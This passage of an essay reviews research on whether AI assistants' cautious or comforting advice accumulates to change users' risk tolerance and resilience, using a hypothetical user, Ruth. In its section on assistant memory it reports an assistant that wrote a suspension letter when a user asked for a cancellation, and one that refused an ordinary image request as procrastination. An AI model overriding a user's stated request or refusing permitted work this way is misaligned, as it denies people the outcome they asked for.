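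In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants who believed that their decisions would teach an AI how to play rejected unfair offers more often, even at a cost to themselves, and they kept doing so after learning that their decisions no longer trained anything. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and payouts ranged from $1 to $6.

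Kool describes this as an example of habit formation. He also concedes, in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that the players' motives are unclear and that the set-up may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The AI gave no advice. The players had their own reason to change their behaviour, and they kept the change after that reason disappeared. This makes it more plausible that people can keep repeating a choice after the original reason for it has gone, but it is not evidence that an assistant's tone has a similar lasting effect.

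The experiments in Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, come closer to steering because the AI did give advice. Participants tested simulated tissue samples for an invented disease by judging whether each sample had more dark or light cells. A supposed AI labelled each sample. It was usually right, but it always mislabelled samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. For half of the participants, these proportions were reversed.

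In one experiment, participants misjudged 35% of those samples while they had the AI's labels and 18% after the labels disappeared. People who had never had the labels misjudged about 5%. In another experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the labels disappeared. The AI had never labelled samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, but people who had worked with it also classified more of these in line with its error.

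An AI's influence can outlast its advice and extend to new cases, even when people know it makes mistakes. In the experiment where the errors hardly fell, 81% of participants had noticed the AI's mistakes. But the test without labels followed in the same session, and the judgements were about coloured dots. Within one session, the influence fell by half in one experiment and hardly at all in the other, so it is hard to predict from these results how much would remain after two months.

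### Feedback between the user and the assistant

The basic formula treats each nudge as independent of earlier ones. But a user who has become more hesitant may ask more hesitant questions and get more hesitant answers. Suppose each nudge is e plus an extra amount, g · x, where x is the existing shift. The extra amount offsets part of the decay, and the limit rises from e/k to e/(k − g). With k at 5% and g at 4%, the limit is 1.00 SD instead of 0.20. If g exceeds k, the shift grows faster and faster until something outside the conversations stops it.

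Glickman and Sharot (2024) describe a similar "snowball effect" in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy, which made leaning toward the more common answer a good strategy.

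New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could change their mind. Before seeing the classifier's answer, they chose "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. There was no such increase when the answers they saw came from people.

The result supports accumulation, since exposure to the classifier's earlier answers changed how participants judged new faces. It is weaker evidence that the influence snowballs, because the classifier learned from one group of people and influenced another, and it did not adapt to the person using it. Participants also stayed below the classifier's own 65%. If users mainly learn to match an adviser, their bias would not exceed the adviser's, so a mildly cautious assistant would make them at most mildly cautious.

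The contrast with human partners also arose partly because the partners' answers were much less biased than the classifier's. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as another person's, the drift was smaller, ending at 55%. People may learn more from a source they take to be an expert machine, and the same assumption would give a confident-sounding assistant more influence.

In a separate task, participants estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their own estimates by about 5 points over five blocks, and the bias grew from block to block. An accurate algorithm made other participants steadily more accurate. When people tried both, they believed the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally. By the same process, an assistant that gave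 good advice about risk could improve its users' judgement over time. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether any of these changes last.

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) gives the user a larger role. They define "drift" as a gradual and often unnoticed move toward a state the person would not typically have reached alone. In their account, people's existing beliefs shape what they ask, and the assistant adapts to them. Over time, people ask a narrower range of questions and feel more confident without having learned anything new.

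Lopez-Lopez and colleagues claim that even accurate answers can contribute to drift. Suppose a user asks in January whether to apply for a new job, and by June is asking how to make her present job more bearable. The assistant could answer the June question well without mentioning vacancies, and a reviewer who checked the reply would find no bias in it. A recommender system that learns from clicks can create a similar loop, though users have more control with an assistant because they choose their own questions.

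The framework contains no new data, so it gives a reason to look for drift but doesn't show that drift occurs. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues stress that drift need not be harmful, since repeated conversations can help people learn and reflect. Ruth, for example, may have stopped asking about other jobs because she has worked out that she likes hers. The researchers advise users who keep rephrasing the same question to pause, or to ask for alternatives and for reasons the current framing could mislead. Doing this regularly would weaken the loop, but users have to notice the pattern first.

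### An assistant that remembers

Influences fade partly because people forget them. An assistant with memory removes some of that protection, because its record of a conversation doesn't fade as Ruth's recollection does. If it stored a note in January that Ruth prefers to wait until work is calmer, it can repeat that framing in September, long after she has stopped thinking that way. The note can have an effect whether or not she has changed, though she could end that effect by deleting the note.

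*When History Overrides Intent* uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases in which an assistant's picture of the user overrides the user's current request. One of its experiments, with 360 participants, compared two forms of this. In one, participants wanted a cancellation letter, but the assistant drew on the earlier conversation and wrote a letter requesting a suspension instead. Of these participants, 75% sent the assistant's version, including 11 who still said they intended to cancel. In the other, the assistant openly resisted, and fewer participants sent a letter, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

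A suspension is milder and easier to undo than a cancellation, so the substitution looks much like a comfort nudge. The experiment shows that conversation history can alter what a person does without her noticing. It does not show how often assistants make such substitutions in ordinary use, or whether people become less decisive as a result. In a related test, all six models kept positions from the earlier conversation, but they differed in whether they acted on them.

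An assistant's memory can also push users toward action. The same research includes one user's account of an assistant that was asked for one last image prompt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. Ruth might have found such an assistant very annoying, but it would not have reassured her that waiting was fine.

### Correction by friends and events

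Outside influences can undo a shift much faster than forgetting does. In the case with 1% decay, the shift would eventually reach 1.00 SD. If Ruth also sees a blunt friend once a month, after every 20 conversations with the assistant, and each visit halves the accumulated shift, it would instead settle into a cycle between about 0.15 and 0.31 SD.

Ruth may also correct herself. *Not all effects are indispensable* lists several processes that can counteract a small effect in everyday life. People sometimes react against pressure, so a third suggestion to wait might irritate Ruth into applying. Some characteristics also tend to return to a stable level, as happiness often does after a change in circumstances. If caution works like that, the effect of the nudges will fade unless they are strong enough to change that level.

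However, friends do not always correct each other. In the study by Maier and colleagues, the human advisers hardly ever challenged anyone's plan. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues add that one person's drift can spread through families and groups of friends. Ruth's friend may pass on much the same advice if she has been asking an assistant about her own career.

People are also more likely to learn from experience that they were too bold than that they were too cautious. Someone who makes a reckless investment with an assistant's encouragement will find out it was a mistake when he loses the money. Ruth will never learn whether she would have got the job, because she did not apply. Each time she waits, nothing bad happens, so she may conclude that waiting was right. Even if assistants encouraged boldness and caution equally often, the effect on caution might therefore last longer.

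### The dispute over small effects

The classic argument that tiny effects add up comes from baseball. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) found that differences in skill between major-league players explain far less of the variation in the outcome of a single turn at bat than people expect.

Suppose baseball players get a hit in 27% of their turns at bat on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Skill then explains about 0.3% of the variation in a single turn, and luck explains the rest. Over 500 turns, good and bad luck largely cancel out while the differences in skill add up, so skill explains about 61% of the variation in players' total hits. Funder and Ozer make a similar argument about psychology in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*.

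Like Ruth's lost salary, a batter's hits stay in the total permanently. The calculation also assumes that the batter's skill is the same on the last turn as on the first. It shows how a fixed difference between people produces large differences in results, but it has no bearing on whether repeated experiences change a person.

*Not all effects are indispensable* calls for evidence that effects accumulate, in response to how published research has used one prominent defence of small effects. Of the 48 papers that had cited the defence, 31 did so to justify the importance of an effect, and none considered any argument against the importance of the effect it had observed. Primbs and Pennington (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, likewise ask for "evidence and falsifiable reasoning rather than bald assertion".

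Research on stereotypes shows why we need evidence to tell whether small influences add up or cancel out. When one person expects another to behave badly, the other may start to do so. Laboratory studies usually test the influence of a single person's expectation, so they could understate the effect in daily life, where many people may share that expectation. But people also go out of their way to prove such expectations wrong, which could make the effect smaller in daily life than in the laboratory. Both arguments are reasonable, but we can't tell from them which process is stronger.

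The same objection applies to assuming that comfort nudges must fade. In the electricity trials, the letters stopped for some households, continued for others and never reached a third group. The researchers kept measuring all three groups for years, so they could determine whether the effect of those particular letters faded.

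## Changes in risk tolerance

Suppose another laboratory offers Ruth a job. Her current job is safe and pays £30,000. The new one pays £36,000, but the laboratory is young, and if it fails during the year she will end up with only £20,000. When she asks the assistant about the offer, it lists seven risks and three benefits, and she turns the job down.

### A cautious choice or a more cautious person

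It would be easy to conclude that the assistant has made Ruth less tolerant of risk. But her choice also depends on her beliefs about the odds and on her means, such as how much she has saved. Economists often separate these influences by giving an income c the value

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

or the logarithm of c when γ is 1. The number γ, called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is higher for people who tolerate less risk. At zero, only the average income matters. As γ rises, a possible fall in income weighs more heavily against a possible gain. In this model Ruth takes the job if the values of its two outcomes, weighted by their odds, average more than the value of a safe £30,000.

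| Ruth's γ | Highest chance of failure she would accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 11% |

Suppose her γ is 5. If she thinks the laboratory has a 5% chance of failing, she accepts the job. If she raises her estimate to 15% because of the seven dangers, she declines, although her risk tolerance hasn't changed. If she also had £10,000 of savings to spend whatever happens, she would accept a chance of up to about 17%, so she would take the job. If her risk tolerance fell, her γ would rise, say from 3 in January to 5 in July. In July she would then refuse a 15% chance of failure that she would have accepted in January, even with the same beliefs and savings.

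To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could give Ruth a reliable figure for the chance of failure and ask her again. The researcher could also offer her gambles unrelated to work, with known odds, and repeat them on other days, because a bad week could lead anyone to turn one down.

A lasting change in Ruth's beliefs would matter too. If months of such lists convinced her that new jobs usually go wrong, that pessimism would also affect decisions she made alone. Accurate information could correct her beliefs, but it would not help someone who already knew the odds and had become less willing to take the risk.

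### Measuring risk tolerance

Economists usually measure risk tolerance by offering people lotteries. For example, a participant chooses between a 50% chance of £20 and a sure amount, which rises from £1 to £19 over a series of questions. Someone who starts taking the sure amount at £6 is more cautious than someone who starts at £10, the lottery's average payout.

Psychologists more often ask people to describe themselves. In a long-running German survey, people answer a single general question about whether they are generally risk-taking or try to avoid risks. On the domain-specific risk-attitude scale (DOSPERT), people rate how likely they would be to do particular things, such as go white-water rafting when the river is high. They receive separate scores for areas such as investment, gambling, health and recreation.

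Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk preference, including behavioural tasks such as lotteries and self-descriptions, to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36. People who took more risk on one measure mostly did not take more on the others, as they would have if the measures captured the same thing. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation was 0.06 between behavioural tasks and self-descriptions, 0.08 among the behavioural tasks, and 0.20 among the self-descriptions.

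Six months later, 109 of the participants took the tests again. Their scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.46 for the behavioural tasks and 0.68 for the self-descriptions. The researchers also calculated a general factor, a single score for what the measures have in common, which correlated at 0.85 over the six months. That makes it about as stable as a personality trait, but it is based on self-descriptions and habits such as smoking, and hardly at all on the behavioural tasks.

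Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found less favourable results in long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. Across 358 measures, the average correlation between measures was 0.17. A common rule of thumb, cited in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, is that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, so random error does not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. The measures probably capture partly different things.

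Anyone studying assistants therefore faces a trade-off in choosing a measure. Lotteries with stated odds are best at separating tolerance from beliefs, but they are the noisiest measure. Bagaïni and colleagues put the reliability of behavioural tasks at 0.25 and that of self-descriptions at 0.61, where 1 would mean no random error. The section "How to design a study that could detect a slow effect" covers what this does to sample sizes. Self-descriptions are more reliable but mix tolerance with beliefs. Ruth might say she would never go rafting because she dislikes risk, or because she overestimates how many people drown.

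Assistants could change users' risk tolerance without affecting the stability of their scores, because a retest correlation measures only whether people keep their places relative to one another. If every user became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would not change. To detect such a shift, researchers need to compare the average scores of people who use an assistant with those of people who do not.

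Any change might also be confined to one part of life. Besides the general factor, Frey and colleagues found separate factors for areas such as health, finance, recreation and work, which were considerably less stable over the six months. An assistant that mostly discusses Ruth's career could make her more careful about jobs while she keeps rock climbing as before. That change would be narrower than the one in the fourth premise, but it might still do her considerable harm.

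### What years of experience can do

The best-known evidence that long exposure can change risk-taking comes from *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2009). The title refers to the idea that people who lived through the 1930s avoided shares for the rest of their lives. Older and younger people surveyed in the same year have lived through different markets, so Malmendier and Nagel calculated a weighted average of the returns each US household had experienced. They then compared households, allowing for age, survey year and household characteristics.

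The published version of *Depression Babies* covers surveys from 1960 to 2007. People who had experienced low share returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were less likely to own shares, and those who owned shares put a smaller part of their savings into them. Recent returns had the strongest effect, but according to NBER's *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), impressions from early in life faded very slowly.

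These findings make it plausible that people's experiences over years affect how much risk they take. They are weaker evidence that risk tolerance itself changes, because people who had lived through poor markets were also more pessimistic about future returns. Someone who expects shares to do badly will buy fewer of them even if her risk tolerance hasn't changed.

In *What makes depression babies different*, Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2024) used an experiment to try to separate two explanations for why people take less financial risk after living through a market crash: changed expectations and changed risk preferences. Some participants lived through a simulated crash as investors, while others learned about it from graphs. The investors then took less financial risk, but the researchers detected no corresponding change in their expectations or risk preferences.

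The difference between living through a crash and seeing it on a graph matters for assistants because they can only describe dangers. Ruth has only read that she might lose a job at a failed laboratory. If descriptions generally have a weaker effect than experience, then the effects of living through a market crash are a poor guide to how much an assistant's warnings could change her, and probably overstate it.

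### What experiments with AI advice have measured

No experiment appears to have measured people's risk tolerance before and after weeks or months of advice from an assistant. Existing experiments measure how much risk people take while they can see the advice or soon after reading it.

In the spring of 2024, Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on how the portfolio performed (*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026). Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, chosen at random, and could revise their own. OpenAI models had generated both portfolios from identical information about the products.

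About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Roughly four in five participants revised their portfolios, typically moving about halfway toward the recommendation. Adding a short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference. People who happened to see the aggressive portfolio therefore ended up with more risk, but no detectable improvement in return for that risk.

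This is good evidence for the second premise, that people act on an assistant's leanings. But the researchers did not test whether the advice had changed anyone's risk tolerance, for instance by offering both groups a new choice without advice.

The closest thing to a test with repeated advice is a master's thesis, *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk* (de Seabra, 2024). Participants saw 64 face-down cards and decided how many to turn over. Each card earned 20 cents, but one wiped out all the winnings. Average winnings are highest at 32 cards, so anyone who chooses fewer accepts lower average winnings for more safety. The 138 people in the analysis played two rounds, and about half of them could consult a GPT-4o chatbot.

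Without the chatbot, 73% of choices were on the cautious side of 32, compared with 49% with it. People without the chatbot also became more cautious in the second round, particularly if they had hit the special card in the first, while people with the chatbot did not. If that pattern held more widely, an assistant might keep people from overreacting to one piece of bad luck.

But much of the effect may have come from participants learning which choice was best on average, rather than becoming more tolerant of risk. De Seabra had instructed the chatbot to base its advice on expected utility theory, adjusted to the risk preference each person stated. A quarter of the choices made with its help were for exactly 32 cards, the number with the highest average payoff, compared with about 7% of the other choices. Both rounds also took place in one sitting with the chatbot still available, and fewer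 than half of those who started the survey finished it.

Experiments with more exposure to AI have measured outcomes other than risk tolerance. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked with an AI daily for a month on assigned kinds of topic. It measured whether they came to prefer talking to an AI over talking to a person. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI predicted the same choice five times in a row to test whether people adapted to the prediction. A lottery task at the beginning and end of the month-long trial could have measured changes in risk tolerance and would have added only a few minutes.

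### A lifetime of advice to people who never change

Slight leanings in an assistant's advice can also matter without changing anyone's risk tolerance. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated people following an assistant's financial advice throughout adulthood. They first had about 1,000 US adults write three messages to an assistant: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings and retire at 65.

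For each year of a simulated life, the program picks messages written by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 replies, and another model converts the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then draws pay changes, job losses and market returns at random, and the next year starts from the result. For example, one simulated 22-year-old earning $29,480 asks for a "somewhat safe" way to begin investing. Based on the reply, they save $6,633 that year, including $5,633 in a diversified share fund.

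The advice does not simply make people cautious. More than 99% of the simulated people who followed it came to own shares, whereas a third of the real respondents owned none. The simulated people also generally held 20 to 30 percentage points more of their wealth in shares than the respondents who invested. Virtually all the simulated people had a substantial savings buffer by the age of 30, while more than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000.

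The advice was also cautious in some ways. About 83% of replies mentioned keeping money within easy reach, although only 6% of respondents had raised it. Young adults were advised to build an emergency fund before buying many shares, and retired people to draw on their savings slowly. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated that a person who chose such portfolios unprompted would have a γ of 5.2, close to the value in the last row of the table for Ruth's job offer. They describe this as moderately risk-averse and within the usual range of estimates.

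Saving money can allow people to take bigger risks later. In Ruth's case, £10,000 of savings raised the chance of failure she would accept from 11% to 17%. An assistant that persuaded her to build an emergency fund in her twenties might therefore make it easier for her to take a risky job in her thirties.

The researchers also ran the simulation separately with messages from different groups of people. Every group faced the same job losses and market returns, so the differences between groups come from what people wrote and how the model replied.

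| Whose messages | Difference in wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with low rather than high financial literacy | 4.1% less (about $46,000) | 2.4 percentage points less in risky assets |
| Women rather than men | 4.1% less (about $60,000) | 3.5 percentage points less in risky assets |
| People who had never used AI for financial advice rather than those who had | 5.7% less (about $100,000) | 4.3% less saved |

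The percentages in the middle column have a margin of error of about three points, so the gaps could be much smaller or larger, but their size is plausible. If shares return five percentage points a year more than bonds, someone with 3.5 points less of her wealth in shares earns about 0.17% less a year. Money she saved at 40 would be worth about 3.4% less by the time she is 60. A user reading a single reply would be unlikely to notice a 3.5-point difference in the recommended portfolio.

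To find out why the recommended risk differed between men and women, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not mention the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women had written, and one-third from the label alone. The label's effect could be a stereotype or a reasonable inference. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey quotes Choukhmane as saying some variation is appropriate because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk.

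Only the simulated people's circumstances, such as wealth, income and employment, carry over from one year to the next. GPT-5.2 has no memory of its earlier replies to them, and their messages come from a newly drawn respondent each year. The simulation gives them no risk tolerance that could fall, so none of them could become more timid. The missing 4% is therefore an accumulated consequence, like the money the saver in the first section lost by leaving £10,000 in a low-interest account.

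The simulation also assumes that people do everything the assistant recommends. If only 37% of a difference in advice reached their portfolios, as in the South Korean experiment, a gap of 4.1% due to investment advice would shrink to about 1.5%. This estimate is rough because the experiment involved a single decision about a hypothetical pension.

### What staying put might cost

It is harder to measure what people lose by leaning toward staying in a job or a relationship, because researchers cannot normally decide at random who leaves. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) set up a website where people struggling with a decision could let a coin toss decide. They tossed more than 20,000 virtual coins. Usually, one side meant making a change and the other meant leaving things as they were. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later.

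For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people whose coin toss came up for change were 11 percentage points more likely to have made one. After six months they were also happier on average, by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only by causing some people to make a change, the whole difference must come from the roughly one in nine whose decision it altered. Dividing a quarter of a point by 0.11 gives a gain of about 2.2 points per person in that group.

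Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions. Suppose an assistant's tendency to recommend waiting stopped five out of every hundred people facing such a decision from making a change. If Levitt's estimate applied, those five would each be about two points less happy six months later, and the other 95 would be unaffected. The average loss across all hundred would be about a tenth of a point, which a survey could easily miss.

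The estimate may not apply to everyone, because the participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's popular work. They were also undecided enough to consult a coin, so the result does not apply to people with a clear reason to stay. Many did not answer the later surveys, and those who did rated their own happiness. For less important decisions, such as whether to go on a diet, making a change had no detectable effect on happiness at six months.

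The result for important decisions also depends heavily on two of them, quitting a job and breaking up. Only these showed a clear gain in happiness at six months, and even for quitting the estimate was very imprecise, from about 0.7 to 9.7 points. For going back to school, the decision closest to Ruth's statistics course, the estimated gain was practically zero, give or take 2.5 points. An assistant that encourages people to keep things as they are could therefore do real harm to someone who would be better off leaving a job, while someone who puts off a course might lose very little.

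## Changes in resilience

Ruth put off her statistics course straight after failing its first assignment. How she responds to failure is a matter of resilience, even if the delay did her little harm. Suppose she enrols again in the autumn and fails another assignment. If months of comforting replies have made her less resilient, she will take longer to recover, or give up sooner, than she would have in January.

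### Three meanings and several measures

Von Boros, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *resiLIR HCP* that researchers use "resilience" in three senses. As a trait, it is a lasting quality of a person. As a process, it is the course of someone's adjustment after a setback. As an outcome, it means that someone's mental health stays stable or recovers quickly despite serious stress. *An integrative process model of resilience in an academic context* argues that none of these is sufficient alone, because a person's qualities take effect through how she appraises and handles a particular difficulty.

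An assistant could affect one without the others. If it calms Ruth down after every setback, her outcomes may be good for as long as she has it, whether or not she could have calmed herself. The fourth premise is about the trait, so testing it requires seeing how she copes without the assistant.

Most studies measure resilience with questionnaires. On the Brief Resilience Scale, people rate how far they agree with six statements, such as "I tend to bounce back quickly after hard times". The Connor-Davidson scale is broader, with 25 items. *Can We Predict Burnout among Student Nurses?* reports that statistical analyses have grouped these items into hardiness, persistence, faith, and social support and purpose. Someone's score could therefore rise because she has made new friends. Windle, Bennett and Noyes (2011) compared 15 resilience scales in *A methodological review of resilience measurement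 scales* and rated both of these among the top three. But they found no gold standard, and all 15 scales relied on people's descriptions of themselves.

Those descriptions may be a poor guide to how people react to stress. Ventus and Söderberg (2024), in *Are In-the-Moment Resilience Processes Predicted by Questionnaire-Based Measures of Resilience?*, gave 177 teachers in Finland a four-item questionnaire about coping, then asked them twice a day for eight working days about their mood and any recent stress. Teachers felt worse after stressful hours, and those who had described themselves as more resilient did not react less strongly. The estimates were imprecise and, if anything, suggested that these teachers reacted more strongly. The questionnaire was also not very reliable, which could have hidden a real link.

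Another method is to compare people's symptoms with the stress they have been under. Von Boros and colleagues estimated how much anxiety and depression people typically report at a given level of everyday stress, then scored each participant by how far their symptoms were above or below that amount. This is useful for studying people who cope by avoiding difficulty. Someone who gave up everything that might go wrong might feel fine, but they would also be under little stress, so their score would not be especially good.

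The two kinds of measure can give different results. In the same trial, 234 health workers in Germany either took a six-week online course in self-care and self-compassion, which involved no AI, or waited for it. Among those who did enough of the exercises, the course improved the stress-adjusted score but made no clear difference on the Brief Resilience Scale. When the researchers included everyone assigned to the course, neither measure changed detectably.

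A persistence task measures behaviour directly by recording whether someone keeps trying to solve difficult problems. This captures part of how people deal with difficulty, but it leaves out recovery and covers only one kind of difficulty. In *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, people operating simulated drones faced either negative feedback or a heavy mental workload. Their emotional reactions to one barely predicted their reactions to the other, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.18. Someone who gives up quickly on fractions may therefore still cope well with criticism from her manager.

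### How comfort could weaken resilience

The argument against comforting people comes mostly from research on anxiety. Suppose a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder fears that he has left the stove on. He asks his wife, she tells him it is off, and his anxiety drops. Because asking brought relief, he is more likely to ask next time, a process psychologists call negative reinforcement. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* adds that many people soon doubt the reassurance and ask for more.

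The relief also means that the man never stays with his worry long enough to find out that he could have borne it, or that nothing bad would have happened. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* describes the relief as temporary and argues that reassurance helps to maintain the disorder by preventing people from disproving their fears. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* points out that asking can also transfer responsibility to someone else. Once his wife has said the stove is off, the man can see a fire as her responsibility rather than his.

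An assistant could remove one natural limit on the cycle of anxiety and reassurance seeking. Friends and relatives lose patience with constant requests, and their answers get worse, but an assistant will answer the fortieth request as kindly as the first. *Excessive reassurance-seeking and anxiety among Chinese new urban older adults* describes two ways in which reassurance seeking might feed anxiety. It may drive away people whose support the person needs, or it may reinforce her doubts about her own abilities. Someone who takes her worries to an assistant might avoid driving those people away but still reinforce her doubts.

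Much of the evidence for the cycle is correlational. For example, people with OCD who seek reassurance tend to have more severe obsessions than those who don't, but the severe obsessions may drive them to seek it. Research on anxious children offers a stronger test, because therapists can teach parents to comfort their children differently.

Psychologists call it "accommodation" when parents change their own behaviour to spare a child distress. *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety* (2019), from the US National Institutes of Health, gives the examples of a parent who sleeps beside a child with separation anxiety and one who stops inviting guests because the child has social phobia. The child feels better at the time but may not learn to deal with the fear.

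Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to 12 weekly sessions of one of two treatments. In one, a therapist gave the child cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the standard talking treatment. In the other, called SPACE, the therapist saw only the parents and helped them accommodate the child's anxiety less. SPACE was about as effective as CBT. Medical Xpress' *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020) reports that symptoms improved significantly in 87.5% of children in the SPACE group and 75.5% in the CBT group.

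Children did well with a therapist they never met, which fits the claim that their parents' comfort had been helping to keep them anxious. But every family received some treatment, so the trial cannot show how many children would have improved without it. Accommodation fell in both groups. It fell further with SPACE, but anxiety did not clearly fall further. *Tele-SPACE*, a later study of 50 mothers who took SPACE in online groups, also found less accommodation and less anxiety, but it had no comparison group.

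SPACE also makes more than one change to how parents respond. Parents learn to acknowledge the child's fear and to express confidence that the child can cope with it, as *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes. They then withdraw one accommodation at a time, following a plan they have explained to the child in a letter. The expressions of confidence may have caused much of the improvement.

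By that standard, the assistant's reply to Ruth in May was half right. The assistant acknowledged how she felt by telling her that her tiredness made sense, and parents in SPACE also learn to acknowledge feelings. But by mentioning the autumn intake, it made the next assignment easier to avoid, and it didn't suggest that she could pass it. The clinical research is therefore an argument against comfort that helps people avoid things, but it gives no reason to make assistants cold.

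Even this argument may not apply to Ruth. She is an adult without an anxiety disorder, and she asked about three different problems in six months. The reassurance cycle depends on the same fear returning and being relieved in the same way. It better describes a user who asks an assistant every evening whether a colleague's email sounded hostile.

### How support could strengthen it

People who can count on help may also need less of it. In the previous section, £10,000 of savings let Ruth accept a riskier job. Similarly, knowing that someone will console her if she fails could let her attempt a harder course. The psychologist Brooke Feeney calls this the dependency paradox. She proposes that people become more self-sufficient when their partner accepts that they sometimes need to depend on someone.

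*The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007) tested the idea in two studies of couples, using the couples' own reports, observations of their conversations, and a laboratory task in which the experimenters controlled how much help one partner appeared to give the other. A blog post, *The Dependency Paradox* (2013), describes the task as a puzzle on which people with more accepting partners tended to refuse hints. The research also followed couples for six months and found that people with more accepting partners pursued their goals more independently.

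Six months is long enough to be relevant to Ruth, and the result is the opposite of what a simple version of the reassurance argument predicts. But the experimenters could not randomly assign people to accepting partners, and partners may find it easier to be relaxed about supporting someone who is already confident and seldom asks for much. "Acceptance" also meant responding sensitively when a person needed support, so a partner who talked Ruth out of sitting the next assignment before she had asked for help would not be a good example.

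The two bodies of research may therefore conflict less than they seem to. The anxious child's parents and the accepting partner both offer comfort, and its effect may depend on whether the person then returns to the difficulty. If Ruth is in a reassurance cycle, she is likely to ask about similar setbacks more and more often while attempting less. If the dependency paradox applies, she is likely to attempt more and, over time, ask for less help with the same kind of problem. Counting her conversations would not be enough to tell which is happening, because someone who attempts more will also have more setbacks to talk about.

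The most direct test of a chatbot's effect on resilience is a trial of Flourish, an app for improving well-being. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, recruited 486 undergraduates at three US institutions in autumn 2024. They randomly assigned the students either to a waiting list or to six weeks with the app, with instructions to use it at least two days a week. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. It talked with students about how they felt and then suggested activities, such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone.

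Students completed the Brief Resilience Scale, which runs from 6 to 30 points, at the start and end of the trial. The average score rose from 18.67 to 19.31 in the group with the app and fell from 19.04 to 18.73 in the waiting-list group. The app group gained about 0.95 points relative to the waiting list, a small improvement of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. About a quarter of the students in each group had dropped out by the final survey.

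The statistical evidence for this effect is weak. If the app made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time (4.7% according to the published text, 3.6% according to the table). The researchers tested more than ten outcomes, so one or two results this strong would not be surprising even if the app had no effect. Several other outcomes also improved, including loneliness and positive mood, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the students knew whether they had the app, and those who expected it to help may have rated themselves more favourably on everything.

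The trial found no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic ability. Students with the app were more likely to say that they bounced back from hard times, but they did not report less distress during a term with exams and deadlines. Cachia and colleagues suggest that the students were too healthy at the start, and used the app too little, for such changes to appear. Alternatively, the app may have improved how students saw themselves more than how they coped.

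Three of the six authors have ties to Flourish. Cachia and Zhao are employees and directors of the company that makes it, and Julian De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, so outsiders can check the analysis. An independent trial that compared Flourish with another app would still be more convincing.

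Sunnie also differs from a general-purpose assistant because its designers wanted it to get users to act and spend time with other people. That goal is closer to what parents learn in SPACE than to a comfort nudge. The trial is therefore some evidence that people can receive regular emotional support from an AI system for six weeks without becoming less resilient, but it doesn't show that Ruth's assistant would have the same effect.

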